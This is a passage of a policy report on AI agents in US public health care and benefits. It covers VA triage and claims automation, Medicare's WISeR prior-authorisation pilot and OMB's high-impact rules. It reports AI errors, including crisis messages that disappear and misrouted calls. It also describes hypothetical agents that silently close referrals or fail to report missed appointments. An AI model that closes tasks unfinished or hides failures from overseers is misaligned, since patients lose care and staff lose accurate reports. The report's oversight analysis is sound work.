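Crisis messages can also fail to appear. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with the story of a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the story, it appeared in none. An agent that looks up a caller's medical record may add this kind of reassuring but irrelevant information. *Large language models for late-life depression* rated the crisis response complete in only 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

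Fixed rules that look for alarming words are more predictable, but those Basu and colleagues tried caught only 10 of the 165 hazards of all kinds. A phone line therefore needs a quick way to reach a person that works even if the software hasn't detected a crisis. If a suicidal caller talks only to the software and then hangs up, the call may be recorded as polite and completed. The clinic might learn of the crisis only after the caller has died, as the VA facility in Columbus learned of its patient's death from a funeral home.

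### Sending the call to the right team

The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight of its locations. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, reports that the share fell from 75 to 26 per cent and that the agent is projected to save 7,200 staff hours a year.

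This could well help patients, since a nurse who isn't rearranging appointments can call back sooner about a fever. But as Yesil points out, fewer calls to nurses do not show that decisions became safer. To find out, Duke would have to check the calls that bypassed the nurses and count how many should have gone to a nurse.

Clinicians are an imperfect standard for judging agents' triage. According to *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, earlier research links nurse-led cancer phone lines to better symptom control and fewer unnecessary emergency visits, but finds that the quality of nurses' triage decisions varies widely. The clinicians who rated the psychiatric cases for Weilnhammer and colleagues gave the same case the same urgency only 63 per cent of the time.

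A misrouted call can sit in the queue of a team that thinks it belongs to someone else. The mistake lasts a day if the team checks its queue daily, but it could last until the patient rings again if the agent has put the call in a queue that nobody uses any more.

Too much caution also causes problems. Of the 786 wrong answers in the psychiatric study, 763 rated the case as more urgent than it was. A clinic that followed such advice would give its earliest appointments to people who could have waited, and patients with urgent needs would wait longer.

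### Booking and following up

Patients or staff notice most booking errors by the day of the visit, when a patient arrives and the clinic has no record of the appointment, or the clinic waits for someone who thinks the visit is next week. If an appointment is valid but too late, the mistake can go unnoticed for much longer. For example, if a doctor wants to see a patient again in two weeks and the agent books a slot in two months, nothing in the calendar looks wrong. A target for fast booking, like the VA's, would not reveal the delay, so someone has to compare the date with the doctor's instructions.

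Follow-up errors can last the longest. Suppose a doctor refers a patient to a heart specialist, and the agent leaves the patient two voicemails, gets no reply and closes the referral. The list of open referrals gets shorter, which a manager may mistake for progress. The doctor assumes the specialist is seeing the patient, but the specialist has never heard of them. The error may go unnoticed until the patient next visits the referring doctor, perhaps a year later. An agency can prevent this with ordinary software that lets the agent keep contacting patients but blocks it from closing a referral until the visit takes place or a clinician agrees.

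### Which tasks can an agent do alone?

The best evidence of safety in real care comes from AI that helps clinicians rather than replacing them. In a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients, some clinical officers, who see patients in primary care there, had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients and 2.0 per cent of patients whose clinical officers did not have this help, a difference that was not statistically significant (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Reviewers found no sign that the AI had caused harm, but the trial showed no clear benefit either.

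The main argument for letting agents book appointments is that software can check a new appointment against the doctor's instructions, and staff can usually reverse a mistake if they find it in time. There is no similarly simple way to check a triage decision that a patient's chest pain can wait.

| Task | What an agent could do alone | What needs a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Give opening hours, directions and help with the website | Respond to a symptom or a problem with a medicine |
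| Intake | Ask standard questions and read the answers back | Confirm symptoms, medicines and allergies before treatment |
| Judging urgency | Move a worrying message up the queue | Decide that a patient with symptoms can wait |
| Routing | Pass on questions about bills or records | Decide where a call about symptoms should go |
| Booking | Move a routine visit within the dates a doctor has set | Approve a date outside them, or the first visit for a new symptom |
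| Follow-up | Send reminders and call again | Close a referral without a visit |

The division is harder to apply than it looks, because an agent has to recognise a symptom before it can hand the call to a clinician. Basu and colleagues found the models weak at this. A clinic could instead ask every caller at the start whether they feel unwell or have any new symptoms, and transfer them to a person if they say yes or their answer is unclear. Many of those calls would turn out to be harmless, so the clinic would save less staff time than the vendor's figures suggest.

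## What can go wrong when agents handle benefits, claims and coverage?

The VA's agreement with Salesforce covers agents that verify benefits as well as agents that take calls. If a verification agent wrongly tells a widow that she does not qualify for a payment, she may never apply for it.

Much of the software that governments already use for benefits follows fixed rules and is not an agent, so its error rates can't be used to predict those of a language model. But it does the same work in the same order, and inspectors have published detailed findings about it. Nobody has yet published such findings about the VA's Salesforce agents.

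### From documents to a decision

Suppose a veteran dies of heart disease and the surviving spouse applies for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly payment to survivors when a service-related injury or illness caused the death. Staff or software must collect the application, death certificate and medical records. They extract facts, such as the cause of death, and apply the rules on which illnesses count as service-related. Then they propose a decision and write to the spouse with the result and reasons.

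The official who signs the decision mostly sees what the earlier steps produced. If the software missed a cardiologist's letter linking a claimant's heart disease to military service, the summary would show no link, and the official could follow every rule and still refuse a valid claim.

An error in the date a benefit takes effect can also change how much back pay a veteran gets. CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, reports that inspectors found wrong dates had led to at least $6.8 million in improper payments on claims under the PACT Act, a 2022 law that widened benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. Possible causes of the errors included poor training and unreliable automated tools.

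According to U.S. Medicine, the VA already uses AI to fill out the toxic-exposure memos it needs to decide eligibility under the PACT Act. If a memo leaves out a posting near a burn pit, the official who relies on it may have no reason to look for the missing posting, even though the memo does not formally decide anything.

### What inspectors found in survivors' claims

The VA began automating burial claims in April 2020. Its software extracts data from application forms and death certificates and applies rules that VA staff wrote. The department says processing time fell from 75 days in 2019 to 38 days by June 2023.

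The department's inspector general (VA OIG) examined 150 automated claims with a funeral bill on file and estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 such claims (83 per cent) contained an error (*Delays in Pension Automation Updates*, 2025). The software handled most burial and plot allowances correctly but usually went wrong on the cost of transporting the body.

A law widened eligibility for transport payments from 5 January 2023, but the software had no rule for passing these claims to a person until August 2023. It refused an estimated 4,000 claims that came with the required evidence, although staff later corrected those. About 2,000 claims were underpaid, by a total of $1.9 million. The pension office had started asking for new rules in August 2022, but didn't fully understand how much the law had changed until the VA's lawyers explained it in March 2023.

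Some claimants ticked "no" when the form asked whether they were responsible for transport costs, but attached an itemised funeral bill showing that they were. One part of the VA's manual allowed staff to treat such a bill as a claim, while another required them to deny payment. The VA at first defended denying payment, then told its pension centres in December 2024 that such a bill could count as a claim.

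The software for survivors' monthly compensation goes further, as it can approve a claim that meets every rule, authorise the payment and produce the letter without any human involvement. It cannot refuse a claim, and sends those it can't approve to staff. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 of these automated approvals from September 2023 to August 2024. It found that the evidence supported most of them, but nearly all had at least one legal or procedural defect in the decision or letter.

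Some defects were minor, such as internal sheets that listed information in the wrong order. More seriously, at least 7,000 notices left out favourable findings, which are facts the VA has decided in the survivor's favour and must normally accept in later reviews. Survivors will find it hard to rely on these findings if they are never told about them. The VA's quality checks missed these problems because reviewers of automated claims checked whether the approval was right, but not whether the letter met the legal requirements.

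Nine of the 160 approvals in the sample had payment errors. From these, VA OIG estimated at least $2.7 million in improper payments, counting both overpayments and underpayments. Its central estimate was $6.7 million, with a wide margin of error. Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes a family whose claim the software approved in two days for $22,692, although the death did not qualify.

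The VA replied that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements, but it agreed to improve the letters, with a target date of 31 October 2026. It also argued that reviewers of automated claims need a different checklist because software lacks "human variance". This is a fair point about software that follows fixed rules, such as the burial software, which made the same mistake repeatedly, so the VA could identify about 5,600 claims from the affected months and recheck them. An agent built on a language model might read two similar funeral bills differently, which would make the affected claims harder to find.

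VA staff make many mistakes too. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that claims processors made at least one error in 34 per cent of cases about reducing a veteran's payments (9,300 of 27,100). That rate isn't directly comparable with the 83 per cent for burial claims, because the tasks differ and many of the burial errors were decisions missing from letters. A fair test of an agent would count its errors and the staff's errors the same way.

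### Do people still decide disability claims?

Disability compensation is a much larger programme. It paid more than $195 billion to 6.9 million veterans and relatives in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress from GAO's chief scientist. The VA's Automated Decision Support system, part of a $485 million contract with IBM, searches a veteran's file and federal records and produces a summary sheet for the employee who decides the claim.

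In 2023 the inspector general found that the system had missed relevant evidence and identified false evidence, which led to inaccurate decisions. The VA changed the system, and The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reported that the inspector general accepted the department's progress last December. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told the newsroom that the system helped him process more claims but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had overlooked.

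Veterans now wait less than three months on average for a decision, down from about five at the start of 2025. Overtime and earlier hiring contributed, so the improvement is not all due to AI. The VA reports accuracy of about 94 per cent for individual medical issues, against a target of 98 per cent, and 84 per cent for whole claims. Accuracy has been below target for more than a decade and is now at its highest in two years, so the shortfall is hard to attribute to AI.

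At a hearing in April, VA officials said that people make the final decisions and that errors had not increased as the VA used more AI. Democrats disputed this (Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, 2026). The argument resumed before a House subcommittee on 13 July. The VA had 600,000 pending claims, 80 per cent of them stuck at the evidence-gathering stage. Robert Orifici, a VA technology official, told members that trained employees decide all disability claims and that AI only supports them (FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*).

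Representative Nikki Budzinski said VA employees had complained that the new tools were producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). She said some examiners felt more like an "unpaid software tester", and that staff cuts had made it harder to keep people involved. FedScoop's account of the hearing includes no error rate from either side.

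Orifici and Budzinski could both be right, because an employee can decide every disability claim and still work from a summary with a page missing. Orifici's assurance also covered only disability claims. Software can approve survivors' compensation without an employee, and it refused burial transport payments on its own. The PACT Act required the VA to explain to Congress how it would follow the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA OIG found that the department's plan did not disclose the fully automated approvals.

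The VA expects to use generative AI for more of this work. Thomas listed document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication", a first pass at the decision. But the department has indefinitely paused a tool that would have proposed disability ratings for employees to approve. Employees using that tool would have started from a suggested rating instead of a summary, and people can rely too heavily on a computer's recommendation.

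### Medicare pays companies to review care in advance

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In its original form, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and seldom requires them to ask permission before treating a patient. Private insurers require this permission, called prior authorisation, much more often.

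In January the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency within HHS that runs Medicare, introduced prior authorisation for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers procedures such as steroid injections into the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

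GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision on the pilot, explains the steps. A doctor sends the request and medical records to a private technology company, directly or through the contractor that pays Medicare's claims. The company uses tools such as AI to check the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, and approves or refuses it. A licensed clinician must make the final decision on a refusal. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times. Doctors may treat the patient without sending a request first, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

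The AI companies earn a share of the Medicare spending they avert, but Medicare reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS reduces a company's pay for poor quality, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that this last safeguard, the appeal, is available only after the doctor has performed the procedure and Medicare has refused the claim. A clinic that can't risk an unpaid bill may cancel the procedure, and then nobody can appeal. Hanson quotes GAO's finding that CMS calculates the companies' pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", so a company could earn money when a wrong refusal leads a patient to go without care.

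Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the letters through a lawsuit, and Hanson described them:

| Company and state | What CMS objected to | The company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit for an initial decision was three | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
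| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It had joined about a month late, and the technical problems did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions | None released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working on 5 February, a month after the original opening date | None released |

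Most of these are ordinary administrative failures. A clinic can't act on a good AI review if the company never sends the letter. Hanson notes that the letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care. But in an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish.

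In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that about 1,000 pages of records on Medicare's trial of AI prior authorisation show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, found doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous", though federal officials told Tahir that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs.

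The best early evidence on use of care is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). In the pilot's first six months, use of spinal steroid injections fell by 7 per cent in the six states and rose by 14 per cent elsewhere. Use of other procedures in the pilot fell by 22 per cent in the six states, compared with 4 per cent elsewhere. Use of procedures that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that the pilot caused the declines.

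The effect weakened in the second quarter, though. The researchers also could not tell whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful, because a patient who avoids a useless injection looks the same in these figures as one who gives up on a helpful one.

Waste is a real problem for CMS, which cites an estimate that it makes up about a quarter of US health spending. Yaver (2026) criticises the pilot in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but acknowledges that Medicare's payment for each service can encourage doctors to order too many. However, an analysis reposted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the affected services, largely because their average price has risen. Prior authorisation does not directly affect prices.

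The future of the WISeR pilot is uncertain. In May GAO concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice that set up the pilot before the notice took effect. HHS had called the notice only guidance. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the notice. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to stop it. Unless they succeed, CMS plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031 and may add more states and services.

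### Private Medicare plans and Medicaid

About half of Medicare patients choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage, and these plans have used prior authorisation for years. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) describes a rise in reports of AI-assisted blanket denials, which have led to class actions and congressional investigations.

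In 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company cut off nursing-home care on the basis of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the program guides care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed the families to pursue those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the program had wrongly denied care.

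In their complaint, the families said that more than nine in ten denials were overturned when patients appealed, and so put the program's error rate at 90 per cent. This is weak evidence about the program as a whole, because they also said that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and those with strong cases are presumably more likely to do so. But the low appeal rate is itself a problem, because it means an insurer can make many wrong denials and rarely have to reverse them.

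A 2024 Senate investigation found that Humana, another large insurer, denied requests for care after a hospital stay at more than 16 times its overall denial rate, according to Kaizen Automation, which sells software in this field. Insurers were introducing AI review tools at the time, but that alone doesn't show that the tools caused the difference.

Errors in Medicaid can remove all of a person's insurance at once. Tennessee hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build TennCare Connect, which helps decide who qualifies. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully ended people's coverage. The court found that the system sometimes failed to load the right data and assigned people to the wrong households. Medicaid compares a household's income with a limit that depends on the household's size, so a child assigned to the wrong one can lose coverage even if every later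 calculation is correct.

### Wrong rules, wrong facts and incentives to deny

Software with a wrong rule applies it to everyone. The burial software had no rule for the new transport law, and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false debts by averaging people's yearly income. Agents might let an agency fix such errors sooner, because it can change an agent's written instructions faster than it can get new code from a busy technology office. But quick changes can also introduce mistakes quickly. And an agent given a contradictory manual, like the VA's on funeral bills, may follow different passages at different times.

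Agents could help most with correcting wrong facts. Fixed-rule software read the "no" on the burial form, but an agent could also read the funeral bill, detect the conflict and ask the claimant about it. It could also search years of medical records for a diagnosis that a veteran forgot to mention. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reported that veterans can already sign a release that lets the VA's automated systems retrieve their records.

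The same agent could also make wrong facts harder to detect. Language models leave facts out of medical notes and sometimes add invented ones, and a fluent summary of a 2,000-page file gives an official little sign of what is missing. When an agent reports "not found", an agency can limit the damage by treating that as a reason to search again or ask the claimant, and never as proof that the document does not exist. It can also let agents add evidence and flag likely approvals, but leave every refusal to a person who has opened the original file. These safeguards would not prevent wrongful approvals like that of the $22,692 claim, which could leave a family with a debt if the VA asks for the money back.

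A company that earns more when Medicare pays less has an incentive to deny requests, and better technology does not remove it. The company could use an agent to find evidence that supports a request, but it would profit more from using the agent to find a reason to deny it, such as a missing signature. An agent also makes it easy to ask for one more document, and each demand gives a tired patient or a busy clinic another reason to give up. CMS could weaken this incentive by paying the companies the same for an approval as for a refusal, much as it already pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of a review whatever the outcome.

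## Which uses count as high-impact, and what must an agency then do?

Before a federal agency lets an AI agent sort patients' calls or draft a decision on a claim, the agency itself must decide whether the use is "high-impact". If it is, the agency must test the software, assess its likely effects and give people a way to appeal, among other duties. Federal AI policy requires none of these steps for other uses, though other laws still apply.

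The test for high-impact uses comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum better known as M-25-21. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum. In it, OMB told agencies to drop "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and adopt AI faster, but also to keep safeguards on AI that could seriously affect people. VA officials later cited the push for speed, and the inspectors who criticised them cited the safeguards.

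### What counts as high-impact

A use of AI is high-impact if the agency relies on the output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on any of the following:

- a person's civil rights, liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
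- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

Most of what the VA does for veterans affects their health or their access to government services. Arguments about whether its agents are high-impact will therefore mostly be about the meaning of "principal basis", which OMB did not define. OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the", so a decision can have more than one. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. OMB also says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a use out of the category.

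OMB also listed 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In health care, they include patient risk assessment, diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance. In benefits, they include deciding applications, checking continued eligibility and detecting fraud. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency must appoint. The agency must publish a summary of the reasons, and OMB can ask to see the original explanation.

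The list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An official who has already concluded that an agent only assists could therefore argue that the presumption never applied and that no explanation is required.

The memo does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, because OMB's definition of AI excludes it. This may leave out the VA's burial software, which refused valid transport claims because it lacked a rule for them. The memo would cover a language-model agent doing the same job.

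M-25-21 does not mention AI agents, and OMB wrote no rules specifically for them, such as a limit on how many steps one may take before a person checks its work. But the memo's definition of AI includes "fully autonomous" systems. OMB also recognised that AI can cause harm when it works in the background or "silently declines to take an action", as an agent might if it never told the schedulers about a missed appointment.

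As of 9 July 2026, no memorandum on OMB's list had replaced M-25-21, and none had agents in its title. The only later memorandum with AI in its title was *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which deals with contracts for language models and expires after two years.

### What the agency must then do

A high-impact label does not ban a tool. It commits the agency to seven minimum practices, most of which leave the agency some discretion.

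| Practice | What OMB requires | What it leaves to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect the results expected in real use | The pass mark |
| Impact assessment | A written account of the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on people's rights, with an independent review and the signature of the official who accepts the risk | The choice of reviewer, who may work for the same agency but must not have helped develop the AI |
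| Monitoring | Further tests and periodic human review, to catch harm and changes in the system | How often to do this, and whether it is "feasible" |
| Training | Regular training for the staff who operate the AI, specific to that system | How often to hold it |
| Human oversight | Oversight and intervention suited to the use, with a fail-safe against serious harm | Whether a fail-safe is "practicable" |
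| Remedies | Timely human review and a chance to appeal | Whether these are "appropriate", and whether to use an existing appeals process |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment | Where this is "appropriate" |

An agency that buys a commercial agent usually cannot inspect the model, but OMB still requires the agency to test it, either by sending the system test questions and observing the answers or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The agency must also state in its impact assessment how it will reassess the system after a significant modification. If Salesforce replaced the model behind a scheduling agent, that could well count as a significant modification, but the agency could only respond if it knew about the change.

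Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices for their high-impact uses. They must safely stop using any AI that does not comply. The VA signed its Salesforce agreement after the deadline, so high-impact agents under that contract have no transition period.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the seven practices where practicable and, where possible, let people choose whether to take part. OMB did not say how large or how long a pilot may be, so an agency could run a busy regional phone line as a pilot for some time.

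The chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, but cannot delegate this power. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

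Few agencies may need waivers. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a comparison of the Trump and Biden rules, reports that the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders both said they expected none. It is easier to decide that a use isn't high-impact than to get a waiver, and that decision exempts it from all seven practices. An "appropriate agency official" can make it by notifying the chief AI officer.

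Langevin also points out that the Biden memorandum required agencies to notify people affected by certain kinds of AI and let them opt out. M-25-21 dropped those requirements but kept appeals. A veteran who doesn't know that an agent drafted a decision can still appeal, but may not think to ask whether the agent missed anything.

### Three agents and the "principal basis" test

Suppose a scheduling agent moves a routine visit by two days, within the dates the doctor set. The agency could fairly say that the agent's output was not a principal basis for anything important, because the doctor decided when the visit should take place and the patient chose the slot. That argument would be weaker if the agent offered a chemotherapy patient a slot three weeks late, because OMB's definition of high-impact covers actions as well as decisions, and the patient chose only from the slots the agent found.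 However, the list of uses presumed to be high-impact does not name scheduling, so an agency that reads the definition narrowly may never record why it considered the agent not high-impact.

**An agent that ranks urgency.** The presumed list includes assessing patients' risk. The order in which a nurse reads messages determines how long each patient waits. If the agent puts a patient with a fever in sixtieth place, the nurse may not read the message until the next morning, when even a correct decision could come too late. Because only the agent decided that this patient could wait overnight, its ranking was a principal basis for the delay. An agency could still argue that a nurse reads every message and makes every decision, while the agent only sets the order, but this argument works only if nurses read all the messages so quickly that the order hardly matters.

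**An agent that drafts a benefits finding.** Deciding benefits claims is also on the list. An agency could say, as VA officials told Congress about disability claims, that trained employees make the decisions. That is a good answer only if the employee opens the medical records and reaches an independent view, rather than just reading "no link to military service" in the agent's draft and signing. The signature looks the same either way, so the classification depends on how staff actually work. It could change when the caseload rises, even if the software stays the same.

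Medicare's WISeR pilot raises the same issue. A clinician must make the final decision on any refusal, so CMS could argue that the companies' AI is not a principal basis for it. Whether that is true depends on how much of the patient's record the clinician reads.

### How the VA classified its chat tools

The VA has already had to apply the test to simpler software. Its staff may use two general chat tools with patients' information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in the transcript of a visit, ask for a draft note and copy the result into the patient's record. The VA is also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool built to listen to visits and draft notes.

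The VA classified the scribe as high-impact and applied the seven practices to it, but it did not classify the chat tools this way, so the practices did not apply to them. In its review of 11 June 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General found that staff were using the chat tools for work similar to the scribe's. Two employees had built an app for sharing prompts, the written instructions that users give a chat tool. Of the 135 prompts in it, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries.

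People chose to share these prompts, so they may not be typical, and the VA cannot measure how much of the tools' overall use is clinical. Interest was wide, with 10,997 people active on an internal discussion site for VA GPT over 90 days. The department offered tips and training but did not check the shared prompts or test what they produced.

VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text. One of the VA's AI leaders acknowledged that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions", which is a reason to test them more carefully before clinical use.

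The leaders also said they had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This was a fair reading of part of M-25-21, which tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risks, but OMB meant trained officials who are accountable for the result. A doctor writing a prompt between patients can check one note but can't measure how often the tool leaves out a drug.

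The VA had few people to do this work centrally. The National AI Institute, the health arm's AI office, had three staff, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's January memorandum. They worked informally with the chief AI officer's team, and neither group coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the chat tools for clinical use. The centre's AI lead told inspectors about only one meeting on AI with the health arm's digital office.

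The inspectors also searched the VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports of errors and near misses a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI. Staff might also classify a report by what happened to the patient, without knowing that software had drafted the note. The patient safety centre asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the listed causes, but the Defense Department agency that shares the system had made no formal decision. The VA also could not identify which records staff had written with AI.

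The inspectors did not identify any patient harmed by the chat tools, and they did not measure the tools' error rates. They relied instead on the study by Asgari and colleagues, which did not test the VA's tools. The inspectors showed that the VA could not tell whether its tools were causing harm, which is a serious problem, but they did not show that the tools had caused any.

The VA agreed "in principle" with the first of the inspector general's three recommendations and fully with the other two. It set April 2027 as the target for all three.

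| Recommendation | The VA's response |
|---|---|
| Define which clinical uses are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | A working group will write guidance on tests before use, impact assessments, monitoring and penalties for misuse |
| Evaluate whether to adapt the scribe's safeguards for the chat tools | The same group will write guidance on quality checks for general AI tools in clinical use |
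| Make AI part of existing patient safety work, and train staff to report problems | The patient safety centre is leading work to track AI incidents in the reporting system, and has supplied material for new AI products |

April 2027 is a year after OMB's deadline and about nine months after the Salesforce agreement. In its response, the VA neither promised to classify the chat tools as high-impact nor suspended their clinical use in the meantime.

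The inspectors faced the same question about their own use of Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They decided it was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions, and said they had checked the output against the originals. Their case is stronger than the VA's because a mistake would have gone into a report rather than a patient's record, but like the VA, they were judging their own use of AI.

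### Hiring tools as a second case

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interprets "principal basis" in much more detail. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo issued on 27 August, advises agencies that an AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own judgment has to justify the decision, and OPM does not claim that human oversight is enough to exempt a tool.

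On this reasoning, OPM considers four uses generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related documents, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring. Even software that scores and ranks applicants can be classed as not high-impact if officials can trace each score to the applicant's answers and review how the software reached it. OPM consulted OMB in developing these views, but they are not official OMB decisions, and M-25-21 prevails if they conflict with it.

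OPM also said the same tools become high-impact if officials approve AI outputs without reading the underlying record, or if their written reasons for rejecting an applicant merely repeat the AI's. An agency could also use these tests for benefits claims. A supervisor could compare officials' reasons with the agent's drafts and check how often the officials opened the original files.

Another OPM condition, that the official would have reached the same decision from the original documents alone, is harder to verify. An agency could check by having officials decide some cases without the AI and comparing the results, but OPM doesn't require this. Independent review also means reading the whole record, which takes time. If an agency reports that AI has made its officials several times faster, they may well have stopped doing the review that kept the tool out of the high-impact category.

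Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected to how it treats applicant evaluations. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries said that summaries and recommendations would logically have a large influence on who gets a job, yet the safeguards could fail to cover the tools that produce them.

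### Should agencies classify their own tools?

OPM issued its memo because it thought agencies were applying the label too often. In the OPM blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, the agency's chief information officer, Adam Starr, called agencies "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard and complained that hiring takes 87 days on average. Officials made a similar case for M-25-21 itself. In an announcement by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, of the office of the federal chief information officer, blamed a "widening gap in adopting AI" largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing.

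They have a point. If paperwork delays a phone agent for a year, patients keep waiting on hold during that year, and an inspector is unlikely to investigate the delay. A separate impact assessment for each of the VA's 79 clinical prompts would also waste time. But neither Starr nor Barbaccia gave a figure for the delay the high-impact label causes. The government's target for hiring is 80 days, only a week below the average, and much of that wait may have nothing to do with AI. The VA's scribe has the high-impact label and still went into use.

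There is better evidence that agencies label too few of their tools high-impact. The VA treated similar work differently depending on which product did it. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that many agencies used the same logic in their latest AI inventories, counting a tool as high-impact only if it makes the decision directly. Agencies have also been slow to follow earlier AI rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify the completion of fewer than 40 per cent of the actions those rules required.

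Officials also have an incentive to decide that a use is not high-impact, because the label immediately creates work for their own team and wrongly withholding it has few consequences for them unless someone investigates. The independent reviewer in M-25-21 examines the impact assessment, which an agency writes only after it has labeled a use high-impact. A wrong decision to withhold the label may therefore go unchecked until the chief AI officer, OMB or an inspector general looks into it.

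Agent platforms make this harder because, like the chat tools, they have no single purpose. An agency might classify a platform once as ordinary office software, and its staff might later use it to build an agent that ranks patients' symptoms. OMB tells agencies to look at the AI's specific output, so the VA would do better to classify each task separately and to review the classification whenever an administrator gives an agent a new tool or topic. Someone outside the team could review every decision that a health care or benefits use is not high-impact. The VA could also run a short test on realistic cases for any agent that deals with patients or claims, however it is classified, so that a wrong classification would matter less.

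## What should the contract require of the vendor?

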